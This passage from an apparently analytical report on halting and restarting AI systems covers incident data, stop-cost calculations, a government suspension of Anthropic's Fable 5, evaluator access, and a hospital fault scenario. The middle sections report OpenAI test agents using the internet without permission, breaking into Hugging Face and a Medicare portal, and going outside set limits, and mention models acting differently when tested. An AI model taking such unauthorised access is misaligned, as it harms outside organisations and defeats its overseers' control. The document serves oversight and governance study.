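A rule about deepfakes and other harmful AI-generated content affects the result even more. Perez instructed the models to treat such content, when it spread through platforms, as a problem of missing authority, because no law required its removal. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If those cases counted as missing technology instead, on the grounds that nobody can reliably filter such content, the share with missing authority would fall from 80% to 41%. The finding that authority is usually missing is therefore much weaker for a hospital or an employer than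 it first appears.

The finding that most systems kept running is more reliable. Of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 83% involved no stop. But the database misses many failures that someone stopped quietly, so 80% is not the rate for AI failures in general.

Mumtaz and colleagues used the same database and found a recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of their 480 incidents, almost three times Perez's share of stops. Most of the gap seems to come from what each study counted. Mumtaz and colleagues searched reports for words such as "recall" and "shutdown", and most of the withdrawals they found came after the harm. Perez excludes withdrawals that follow a completed harm. He counts the mall case as having no stop because the robot resumed its patrol after hitting the child, even though the mall took its robots out of service within days. A keyword search would probably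 count that case as a withdrawal, and might also count an article in which critics only demanded a suspension.

The two studies also looked at different incidents. Mumtaz and colleagues left out malicious misuse and misinformation, where there is often no single product to withdraw, while Perez kept many such cases. It is also not entirely clear what Perez counts as a stop. He includes Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after the death of Elaine Herzberg, although the harm had already happened. Together the figures suggest that organisations often withdraw a system after it has done damage, but seldom interrupt it in time to prevent that damage.

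### False alarms and late stops

Suppose a nurse at Hospital C reports a suspiciously low score in the evening, and nobody can explain it before morning. Let p be the probability that the software has a real fault. Let S be the expected extra cost of one night without the software, and L the expected extra cost of one night with faulty software still running. Leaving it on costs p × L on average and switching it off costs S, so the hospital should stop it if

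p > S / L.

Suppose a serious injury costs €1.5 million and faulty software would lead to such an injury on one night in 50. L is then €30,000. Suppose also that with the software off and an extra nurse making regular checks, the lack of alarms leads to a serious injury on one night in 1,000. That costs €1,500 a night on average, plus €400 for the nurse, so S is €1,900. The hospital should stop the software if the chance of a fault is above about 6%.

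Now suppose there is no extra nurse, and one night in 100 without the software leads to a serious injury. This is still safer than using the faulty software, because staff who know it is off will check patients themselves, while staff who trust a low score may not. S rises to €15,000, and the hospital should switch the software off only if the chance of a fault is at least 50%. All these numbers are invented, but the comparison shows that a hospital with a good fallback can justify stopping on weak evidence.

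A single report is weak evidence of a fault. The software misses about two patients a month even when it works as designed, so if nurses report every miss, a report will arrive about one day in 15 without any fault. Suppose the chance of a fault was 1% beforehand, and a fault would produce such a report on half of all days. One report raises the chance to about 7%, which only just justifies stopping the system when the fallback is good. A second report the next day raises it to about 36%.

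If the hospital stopped the software after every report, the expected misses alone would cause about 24 needless stops a year, costing roughly €46,000. Staff might also take the stops less seriously. It would be cheaper to have someone on call who can read the log within an hour, and to check patients with low scores by hand until then.

In practice, people seem more likely to stop too late than too early. Pilots are required to abandon an unstable landing approach and circle round, and they have the means and authority to do so. But Perez cites research showing that they do it in only about 3% of cases. Continuing probably feels normal because most such landings end well.

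Stopping too much also does harm, which can outlast the stop. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because the order assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed, and the government issued a second one. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Stopping only one ward or one function reduces S, so it is easier to justify early.

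The formula is least helpful when L is enormous and p is unknown. If a failure could kill thousands of people, the formula would justify a stop on almost any suspicion. A sensible rule for such cases would allow an immediate stop that expires after a short time unless someone produces better evidence, as Perez proposes for emergency orders.

### Halted but not safe

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, in Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to keep up their pressure. Later that night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters cut off its fuel and, following railway instructions, switched off its electrical breakers. The air pressure slowly leaked away. Shortly before one in the morning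 the train began to roll, and it derailed in the middle of the town. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The train had been standing still for hours, and the firefighters dealt with the fire correctly. But when they shut down the locomotive, they also removed something that was holding the train in place. Canada then introduced new rules on how to secure a parked train.

A stopped AI system is in a safe state when it can do no further harm and nothing that relied on it is left unprotected. The EU AI Act requires producers of high-risk systems to let a human overseer halt the system "in a safe state", but does not define the term. If the ward has cut back its routine checks because the warning software monitors the patients, switching the software off leaves them less safe than before the hospital bought it. A stopped agent may leave scheduled tasks, open orders or unsent messages,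 and someone has to cancel or finish each one.

The fallback is how people do the work while the system is off. Perez suggests that hospitals, banks and utilities should have to maintain a defined minimum service during that time, rather than their full normal service. A hospital would have to be able to decide which patients need care first, and a bank would have to be able to authorise payments. He finds no such duty in American continuity rules or in the AI laws he examined. Existing plans often cover computer failures in general, but they do not require an organisation to show that it can deliver the service without AI.

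A written fallback procedure can fail the first time anyone tries it. Newer nurses who have only worked with alarms may not know how often to check a patient without them. Hospital C could switch the software off for one planned shift every few months, with extra staff present, to see what goes wrong. This would be about as disruptive as a single needless stop.

Making the system safe can destroy evidence. Restarting a server may clear its memory, and restoring the old version may overwrite the faulty one. Before changing anything, the hospital should copy the logs, the notes behind the wrong scores, the alarm threshold and the version number. If copying takes ten minutes and patients are at risk now, the hospital should first stop the alarms from influencing care and then make the copies. An agent's logs need to be stored where the agent cannot edit them. A bill introduced in the US Congress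 in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to preserve the model and its operating data when a stop is ordered.

Some harm is easier to delay than to stop. Perez proposes a waiting period for certain actions that are hard to reverse, so that a large transfer stays pending and a deleted file remains recoverable. Waiting could hurt someone if the action is urgent, so he would allow exceptions.

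### What has to be true before a restart

The most thorough example of a stop and restart is the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS had pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Regulators let the aircraft keep flying for more than four months after the first crash. After the second, China grounded it on 11 March, European regulators on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March, before anyone had formally established the cause.

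The FAA's order took effect immediately, but aircraft already in the air could fly on to their next planned landing because they could not safely stop operating mid-flight. Airlines then used other aircraft or cancelled flights, an expensive but safe fallback.

The order had no end date. The FAA lifted it in November 2020, twenty months later, after Boeing had changed the software and the FAA had reviewed both the software and new pilot training. Owners still had to complete a list of required changes to each aircraft before it could carry passengers. Perez points out that the return depended on proof that the risk was gone, not on the end of the accident investigation. The same was true of the Boeing 787, which regulators grounded in 2013 after two battery failures and allowed back once airlines had modified the battery system.

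Investigators may need months to explain why an AI model misreads an abbreviation, but the hospital can restart the system sooner if the software company removes the dependence on that abbreviation, or returns to a model without the fault, and tests show that the change works. If nobody can say what would have to change, the hospital has no reason to restart the system merely because time has passed.

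The test should include the cases that failed, similar cases not yet known to fail, and the older tests, since a repair can cause new faults. If 300 varied test notes produce no error, the fault probably affects fewer than 1% of such notes. If the patients have changed but the software has not, as with Michigan's sepsis alert during the pandemic, the tests have to use data from current patients.

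The oversight committee can judge the results, but a single reviewer may not be enough. The FAA had approved the original design of the 737 MAX, so European regulators made their own assessment and cleared the aircraft two months after the FAA did. A hospital usually cannot repeat all of a software company's tests, but it can test the system on its own set of notes and refuse to restart it if the company will not share its test results.

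The hospital can restart the system in the same stages it used to introduce it, from a silent trial to a single ward, while nurses continue their manual checks. Before restarting, the hospital should agree on the result that would lead it to stop the system again.

Perez compared forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping a system. None of them specifies who may put a system back into service, or on what evidence, so for now operators have to write their own restart conditions.

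### When someone else stops the system

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its most capable model. Three days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected users. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and it took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

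The blogger Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. At 9:59 that evening it failed. The error message named another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, as the replacement.

Perez's questions show how broad this stop was. The government wanted to exclude some users, but Anthropic could only suspend the whole service in time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish the nationality of their AI users. Such controls would allow a narrower stop next time, but every user would have to prove their identity.

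The government used export-control powers, which lawmakers did not design for halting AI systems. It cited a method of getting around the model's safeguards as evidence but published no specific security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models could do similar things, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company was losing business, so its view is not neutral. Without the government's evidence, an outsider cannot estimate p or L.

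Nobody asked the operators, although they had to deal with the consequences. Suppose the larger AI firm in the hospital example had been Anthropic and the warning software had used Fable 5 to process nurses' notes. If Hospital C were in France, the notes would have stopped counting towards the scores at about four on Saturday morning, with one doctor on duty. This would have happened without the hospital finding a fault, making a decision or receiving a request. Unless the software company was following the news, it would have learned of the stop from an error message.

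Switching to Opus 4.8, the obvious response, would have meant replacing one language model with another, which is what caused the earlier fault at Hospital C. A substitute that nobody has tested on the hospital's notes is a new system. The software company would have needed either a second model that it had already tested or a tested way of calculating scores without the notes, and in both cases an automatic message to the wards. Keeping a second model ready means paying for every test twice. That is probably worth it for software that patients depend on at night, but a tool that drafts emails can stay off.

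Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the day after the government lifted its controls. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) puts the suspension at 19 days. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, or filter, that blocks the method the government had objected to. Perez considers this a good example of restarting a system in stages and on evidence, and notes that no law required it.

The restored service differed somewhat from the original. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* reports that when the new filter blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. The company warned that the filter could also block harmless requests during ordinary programming work. An operator could therefore ask for one model and sometimes get an answer from another. The terms had also changed, with usage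 limits until 7 July and payment by usage credits after that.

*Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter report, says the models are back on platforms that Anthropic controls, so an operator that rented Fable 5 through another company's cloud may have had to ask that company when access would return. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement between the company and the government a fragile truce, which suggests that operators should not count on this being the last stoppage.

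An operator in this position has to decide for itself whether to restart, because Anthropic and the US government had only settled whether Fable 5 could be sold. Neither had tested whether the changed service still processed Hospital C's notes correctly. The software company would have to rerun its tests, measure how often the new filter diverted a nurse's note, and record which model had produced each score. If the substitute had worked well for 19 days, keeping it might be the safest choice.

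## AI companies that deploy their own systems

When Fable 5 came back, a software company that had switched to another model could refuse to return to it. An AI company that runs its own model has no separate operator who could refuse, because the same company builds the system, uses it, pays for it and decides whether it is safe enough to keep running. Every day, staff at AI companies use unreleased models for programming and research, and test them for dangerous abilities before anyone outside can buy them.

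### What changes without a customer

Hospital C monitors the warning software because its own patients depend on it. If the software fails, the hospital can complain, withhold payment, refuse an update or sue. A research team that distrusts its company's internal model can complain only to colleagues, and it has no contract to enforce against its employer. The EU's rules for operators are also less effective here. They require the operator to warn the producer, but if the two are the same company, the warning stays inside that company.

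The company also has the strongest models before anyone else does, sometimes with fewer protections. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the safeguards around its public models did not cover the security tests that led to July's intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI left out some safeguards deliberately, because a model that refuses dangerous requests won't reveal what it could do. But during these tests OpenAI also wasn't running its existing monitoring system, which reads the reasoning its models write down as they work.

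Reviewers inside the company also face commercial pressure, since they draw its salary and often own its shares. Even if they are honest, they may reach the wrong answer by considering only the company's interests. Suppose pausing a test costs the company €200,000, and an agent that escaped from it would do €10 million of damage. By the earlier rule, the company should pause if the chance of an escape is above 2%. But if it expects to pay for only a fifth of the damage, an escape would cost it €2 million, and its own threshold rises to 10%. When the chance is between 2% and 10%, the company gains by continuing, even though pausing would be better for everyone taken together.

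### Who inside the company can stop what

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names two bodies that reviewed the company's response. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's safety leaders, assesses what new models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, and makes recommendations to management. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees safety. In 2024 OpenAI announced that this committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

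The power to delay a release would not have helped in July, because the model mainly responsible for the intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy gave a Responsible Scaling Officer the job of approving decisions on training as well as deployment. The company appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A founder has the standing to stop a project but also has a lot to lose by doing so.

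Anthropic also writes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. A board or an outsider can use a report as grounds to ask for a stop, though the report itself cannot force one.

| Who | Task | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's on-call staff | Judge alerts as they arrive | A test or training run |
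| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Assesses models and safeguards | Nothing directly; it advises management |
| OpenAI's board safety committee | Oversees safety practices | A release, under the 2024 announcement |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves training and deployment under the 2024 policy | Either one, by withholding approval |

In an emergency, the on-call staff matter most. After July, OpenAI said it would set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This is an improvement because a responder who is still unsure after half an hour now has to stop the run.

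### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's two August accounts and its OpenAI (2026) announcement of 21 July give most of the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Who learned what | Who halted what |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission | Nobody |
| 27 June | An alert reached OpenAI's on-call staff, who traced it to a security test | Nobody; they advised that the test need not stop |
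| 5–7 July | An outage led OpenAI's responders to a compromised internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected them | Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face told the public, without knowing whose agents they were | |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe | |
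| 19 July | A new alert reached OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents and told Hugging Face | OpenAI blocked the test from running at all |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI found one more version of the model still in use | OpenAI shut down the model's whole family, the last version on 29 July |

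Hugging Face found the intrusion that OpenAI had caused during a test. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered its own role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. There was no customer to notice the fault, so that job fell to a company that had never agreed to take part in the test.

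Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier warning signs and failed to act on others. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, the on-call staff found the right test but let it continue. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not clearly understand what the other team had seen in late May. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of these early signals.

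The last row of the table suggests another weakness, that a company may not know about every system it is running. OpenAI had reported by 23 July that everything involving this family of models was off, but six days later it had to shut down another version. A company can't stop a system it doesn't know about, so it needs the same kind of inventory as a hospital committee.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the incident, to answer by 1 October. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hawley called it reckless to have continued testing after detecting the behaviour. That is hard to dispute in hindsight, but it is fairer to judge the June decision by what the on-call staff knew at the time and whether anyone had told them when they must stop a run.

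### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate independently. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and METR took no payment for the work (METR, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the resulting analysis was 91 pages long, while OpenAI's own report was 37.

The analysis was long, but OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope. The investigators could therefore study what the agents did, but not whether people at OpenAI should have stopped them in June. Redwood Research adds that the investigators were free to describe the terms of their engagement, but OpenAI could remove other non-public information from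 what they published.

METR has since said that a fuller investigation would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved, The Decoder reports. It would also check whether the company's remedies address the causes, and METR expects it to take weeks or months. Six days were enough to establish important facts about the agents, but hardly enough for an investigation of this scope.

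### The Medicare portal and the tests with Irregular

On 18 June 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and at least ten days after finding out. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion into its systems within days. Until OpenAI's report, the government may have had no reason to search its records or warn anyone.

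Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had entered the real systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR is investigating those cases as well.

Meta blamed a failure in tests run with Irregular, a security contractor, on the way Irregular had configured them. That may well be the cause, but it leaves open who was supposed to check the configuration, watch the test and stop it. Under the drug-trial rules described earlier, a sponsor can hand such tasks to a contractor but remains responsible for them. An AI company that hires someone to test its model should accept the same rule, since it chose the contractor and supplied the model.

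California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew of. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint says OpenAI had made 27 incidents public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* adds that the complaint also mentions access to Australian government websites in June, which seems to include the Medicare case.

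No court has tested these claims, and a company can lose control of an agent without the agent attacking anyone. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman said that every major AI company faces the same problem, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

OpenAI announced the 30-minute rule on 26 August. According to the complaint, on 20 September OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had gone outside its limits, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that is right, either nobody classed the alert as one of the most severe, the page went out late, or the responders did not follow the rule. The 30 minutes start when someone is paged, so the rule does not limit how long an alert can wait in a queue before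 then.

California wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If a court found that each of the two named defendants committed 80 violations, one per incident, the penalties would total $400,000. That amount would barely affect a company's decision whether to pause a large training run, but the ordered changes and surrendered profits could matter far more.

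### Embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access of an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the reasoning. Outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release, which is too late to catch failures that begin in training or internal use. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which nobody can test by questioning a model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it hopes to do this work, but the July prototype fits its argument well, since a test before release would never have taken place.

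Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR, an outside evaluator, internal access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

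Other evaluators get less access than METR. Anthropic is setting up three tiers, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, in the lowest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish, partly to protect trade secrets.

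Evaluators also need financial independence. Anthropic says they should not own shares in the company they evaluate, though many of its own reviewers presumably do. Yet Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which also pays it directly for the evaluation work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company. That seems right, because Accenture could lose more by upsetting Anthropic than it earns from the evaluation.

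OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the assessors are good choices but that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised two months earlier.

Giving outsiders access creates its own security risk. METR (2026) reported that someone had stolen one of its keys to a partner company's models through a researcher's compromised personal system. METR noticed a jump in usage that no evaluation explained, cut off the access and told the company. Its security consultant found no damage beyond the one key. Still, every evaluator with deep access gives thieves another way to reach a company's models, so evaluators need security that matches their access.

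### The White House accord and safety cases

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

A company could meet all three commitments and still repeat July's mistakes. OpenAI already had a board safety committee, and its internal controls produced an alert on 27 June. An auditor might have noticed that the on-call staff had no clear rule for stopping a run, but only if the audit covered that question. The accord could still be useful if the companies publish what their auditors examined and what the auditors were not allowed to see.

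Another proposal is to require a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use, before training continues. British offshore oil operators have had to submit safety cases to a regulator since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people. An AI company would have to explain, for instance, why its agents could not leave the test environment and what would happen if that explanation were wrong.

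In August, OpenAI similarly held back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence from smaller ones, and restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI may have weighed the evidence carefully, but it both wanted the run and decided that the evidence was good enough.

Outside approval doesn't by itself fix a bad safety case. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had written a safety case, which was approved with the help of an independent adviser. An official review in 2009 found that the manufacturer had left many hazards unresolved and that everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An outside reviewer of an AI safety case therefore needs the time and access to try to prove it wrong.

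### Should outsiders be able to stop a run?

The companies have good arguments for governing themselves. Their staff know the systems best and can stop a run in minutes, while an authority might need days to understand the problem. Some of the evidence would help attackers if it became public. Companies sometimes stop at their own expense, as OpenAI did when it paused part of its training after July. Outsiders can also make poor use of the power to stop a system, as the US government arguably did with Fable 5 in June.

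But self-governance failed in July where it should work best. OpenAI's staff had the knowledge, access and power to stop the test but let it run. Competition makes such decisions harder, because a company that pauses alone may fall behind. Perez notes that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies publicly called in July for an international capacity to slow AI development deliberately. They would have had little reason to sign if they thought their own employer could handle this alone.

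Access also does not give evaluators the authority to stop a system. If METR's staff at Anthropic saw a dangerous run, they could only warn the company and later publish a report. Perez finds that US law does not assign anyone the power to halt an AI system in operation. State AI laws such as California's require reports or assessments, and a presidential order of June 2026 leaves open who may halt a deployment. He wants lawmakers to give authorities emergency powers to order a stop, and to give both authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence.

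Giving evaluators the power to stop the system themselves would probably be a mistake, because they would become partly responsible for running it, and the company could then blame them for any run they had allowed. It would be better to let an evaluator take urgent evidence straight to an authority without the company's permission. The authority could then order a temporary stop that expires by default, as described earlier. The company would keep its own duty to stop at once, and it could challenge the order in court.

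*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking her FRONTIER Act bill to expand incident reporting and to require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Leadership Now Project, an outside group, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. If a law used that wording and "deployment" meant release to customers, it would not cover the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI ran that model only in-house.

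## One failure followed from first report to restart

Hospital C cannot influence how an AI company runs its models, but it can decide in advance what its staff will do when a model fails. The first time the larger AI firm replaced its language model, nobody was reviewing the alarms and a patient suffered lasting harm. Suppose the same fault occurs after the three hospitals have prepared for it. They share an oversight committee, and each system owner has a deputy. The contract requires the software company to pass on notice of every model change and to show the model version beside each score. All figures for the three hospitals, including times and costs, are invented.

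### Two extra missed patients a day

Ten patients a day deteriorate across the hospitals, about 7 at Hospital A, 2.7 at Hospital B and 0.3 at Hospital C. The software normally catches 80% of them and misses two a day. The new language model misreads the nurses' abbreviation for laboured breathing, so the software catches only 60% and misses four a day, two more than usual.

| Time until the hospitals find the fault | Extra missed patients (invented) |
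|---|---|
| 3 days | 6 |
| 9 days | 18 |
| 30 days | 60 |

Nurses will notice some of these patients on their rounds, so a missed patient does not always come to harm.

The fault hardly changes the number of alarms. If the hospitals admit 60,000 patients a year and the software wrongly flags 10% of those who do not deteriorate, the daily total falls from about 23 alarms to about 21. The total often varies by five in either direction by chance, so the drop would take more than three weeks to become noticeable. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* notes that faults which suppress alerts can go undetected for long periods, and that changes outside the alert tool are a common cause.

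It works better to count the misses. In three days 30 patients deteriorate, and the software should miss about six of them. With the fault it misses about 12. If nothing had changed, the chance of 12 or more misses would be

P = sum of C(30, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(30 − k) for k = 12 to 30 ≈ 0.0095,

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to pick k patients out of 30. That is about 1 in 105. If the hospitals repeated the count every three days, chance would produce a false alarm about once a year, which they could live with. The sum treats each miss as independent, so a week with many chest infections could bring more false alarms than that.

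A limit of 12 is less likely to catch the fault. The faulty model averages 12 misses per group of 30 patients, so a single group reaches the limit 57% of the time, and at least one of two groups reaches it 81% of the time.

The count also comes later than this arithmetic suggests, because staff can't count a miss until they have established that the patient deteriorated and read the chart. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in clinical use for 18 to 24 months. The outcome typically became known after 24 to 72 hours for the system that predicted deterioration, and took 3 to 14 days for a sepsis model. Suppose the 30 cases take three days to collect, the last outcomes take another three, and a clinician needs three more to read the charts. The alarm can then come no earlier than day nine, after 18 extra misses. The first count may fall short of 12, so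 the average wait is just over 11 days, or about 23 extra missed patients. A hospital that checks its charts once a month could miss 60.

Kopanitsa found that missing and delayed input data gave an earlier warning than outcomes did. Checking for such gaps and delays would not help here, because the nurses' notes arrive complete and on time and the model then misreads them. A fixed set of test notes would reveal the fault on the first morning. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* proposes a similar panel for models that communicate with patients, because hospitals cannot reliably detect silent version changes. The panel is based on the control samples that laboratories run. The three hospitals have not yet set up such a test, so they depend on a nurse to notice the fault.

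### From Tuesday to the restart

| When (invented) | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 08:00 | Larger AI firm | Replaces its model without telling anyone |
| Wednesday, 15:10 | Nurse at Hospital C | Finds a patient with laboured breathing and a low score, calls the doctor and reports the score |
| Wednesday, 15:30 | Safety reviewer | Grades the report by its worst likely result, death, and pages the deputy system owner |
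| Wednesday, 16:00 | Deputy system owner | Reads the log, sees that the model version changed on Tuesday and tells the software company |
| Wednesday, 16:15 | Deputy system owner | Restricts the software and returns the wards to manual checks |
| Wednesday, 16:30 | Deputy system owner | Warns Hospitals A and B through their shared channel |
| Thursday, 08:00 | Hospitals A and B | Finish putting the same restriction in place |
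| Thursday, 10:00 | Software company | Confirms the change and asks the larger AI firm for the old model |
| Thursday, 14:00 | Oversight committee | Confirms the restriction and sets restart conditions |
| Thursday, 18:00 | Larger AI firm | Restores the old model |
| Friday | Hospitals, software company and health authority | Deal with the legal report, the patients and the money |
| Friday to the second Tuesday after it | Hospitals and software company | Investigate, collect 60 new cases and read the charts |
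| Wednesday, two weeks after the report | Oversight committee | Lifts the restriction |

The deputy's decision at 16:15 depends on the version number. A missed patient is twice as likely with the fault as without it, so if she had put the chance of a fault at 1%, one report would raise it to only about 2%. But the log shows a model that nobody announced. If one in five such changes causes a fault, the report raises the chance from 20% to 33%, far above the 6% at which stopping was worthwhile for a hospital with an extra nurse. (In that earlier calculation a fault produced a report every other day, so a single report was stronger evidence.) If she stops the system, two times out of three there will be no fault, and Hospital C will have used a nurse's shift unnecessarily.

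She restricts the software rather than switching it off because its alarms still catch six patients in ten. The danger is that its low scores falsely reassure staff. Nurses keep answering alarms but check every patient on the old schedule, whatever the score, which requires that they still know the schedule. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026) warn in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that relying on these models can erode staff skills until a failing model is hard to take offline. They want professionals to practise important tasks regularly without AI, as the hospitals' staff do in planned shifts without the software.

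Hospital C treats only 3% of the patients who deteriorate, so the message at 16:30 matters more than the restriction at 16:15. By 08:00 on Thursday, the fault has run for two days at Hospitals A and B and caused about four extra misses. Estimates after that point are based on the assumption that manual checks make up for what the software has lost, which may be optimistic for the first night.

On Thursday Hospital A searches its logs for notes containing the abbreviation. It finds a patient who reached intensive care several hours late and will stay longer as a result. This probably changes the case from a near miss to a serious incident. Under the EU medical device rules that probably apply, the software company has to report it within 15 days in most cases, or within 10 if it involves a death or an unexpected serious decline in health. Hospital A sends the company the facts on Friday.

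A doctor at Hospital A tells the patient and her family what the hospital knows so far and when they will hear more. The hospitals trace every other patient whose notes contained the abbreviation, including those who have gone home.

Manual checks need one extra nurse a night at Hospital C, three at Hospital B and six at Hospital A. At €400 a shift, Hospital C pays for 14 nights and the other two for 13, which comes to €52,400. The health authority releases this sum from the money it set aside for the fallback. It also warns any other hospitals for which it has bought the software, but takes no part in the decision to restart.

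The investigation needs the old model, which the company has, and the logs from the day of the change. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Previews to AI Cybersecurity Guidances* (2025) lists secure, verifiable model backups among the measures the Council plans to cover. Logs can be lost sooner than people expect. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study on chest X-rays, kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days. The researchers extracted one site's data after that period and could not reanalyse them. If the three hospitals had the same limit and found their fault on day 30, they would be losing Tuesday's records as the investigation began.

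The software company runs 300 varied, invented notes through both models. The new model misreads the abbreviation wherever it occurs, and the old one makes no errors. The committee asks for more evidence before lifting the restriction, even though the old model worked on Monday, because the company may have adjusted other parts of the product to suit the new model and because invented notes may differ from real patients' notes.

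It therefore also sets a limit of 17 misses among the next 60 patients who deteriorate. Software that catches 80% would stay within this limit about 96% of the time, and software still catching only 60% would do so about 4% of the time. Reusing the earlier threshold of fewer than 12 misses among 30 would have let faulty software pass 43% of the time. The larger sample is the main reason the restart takes two weeks.

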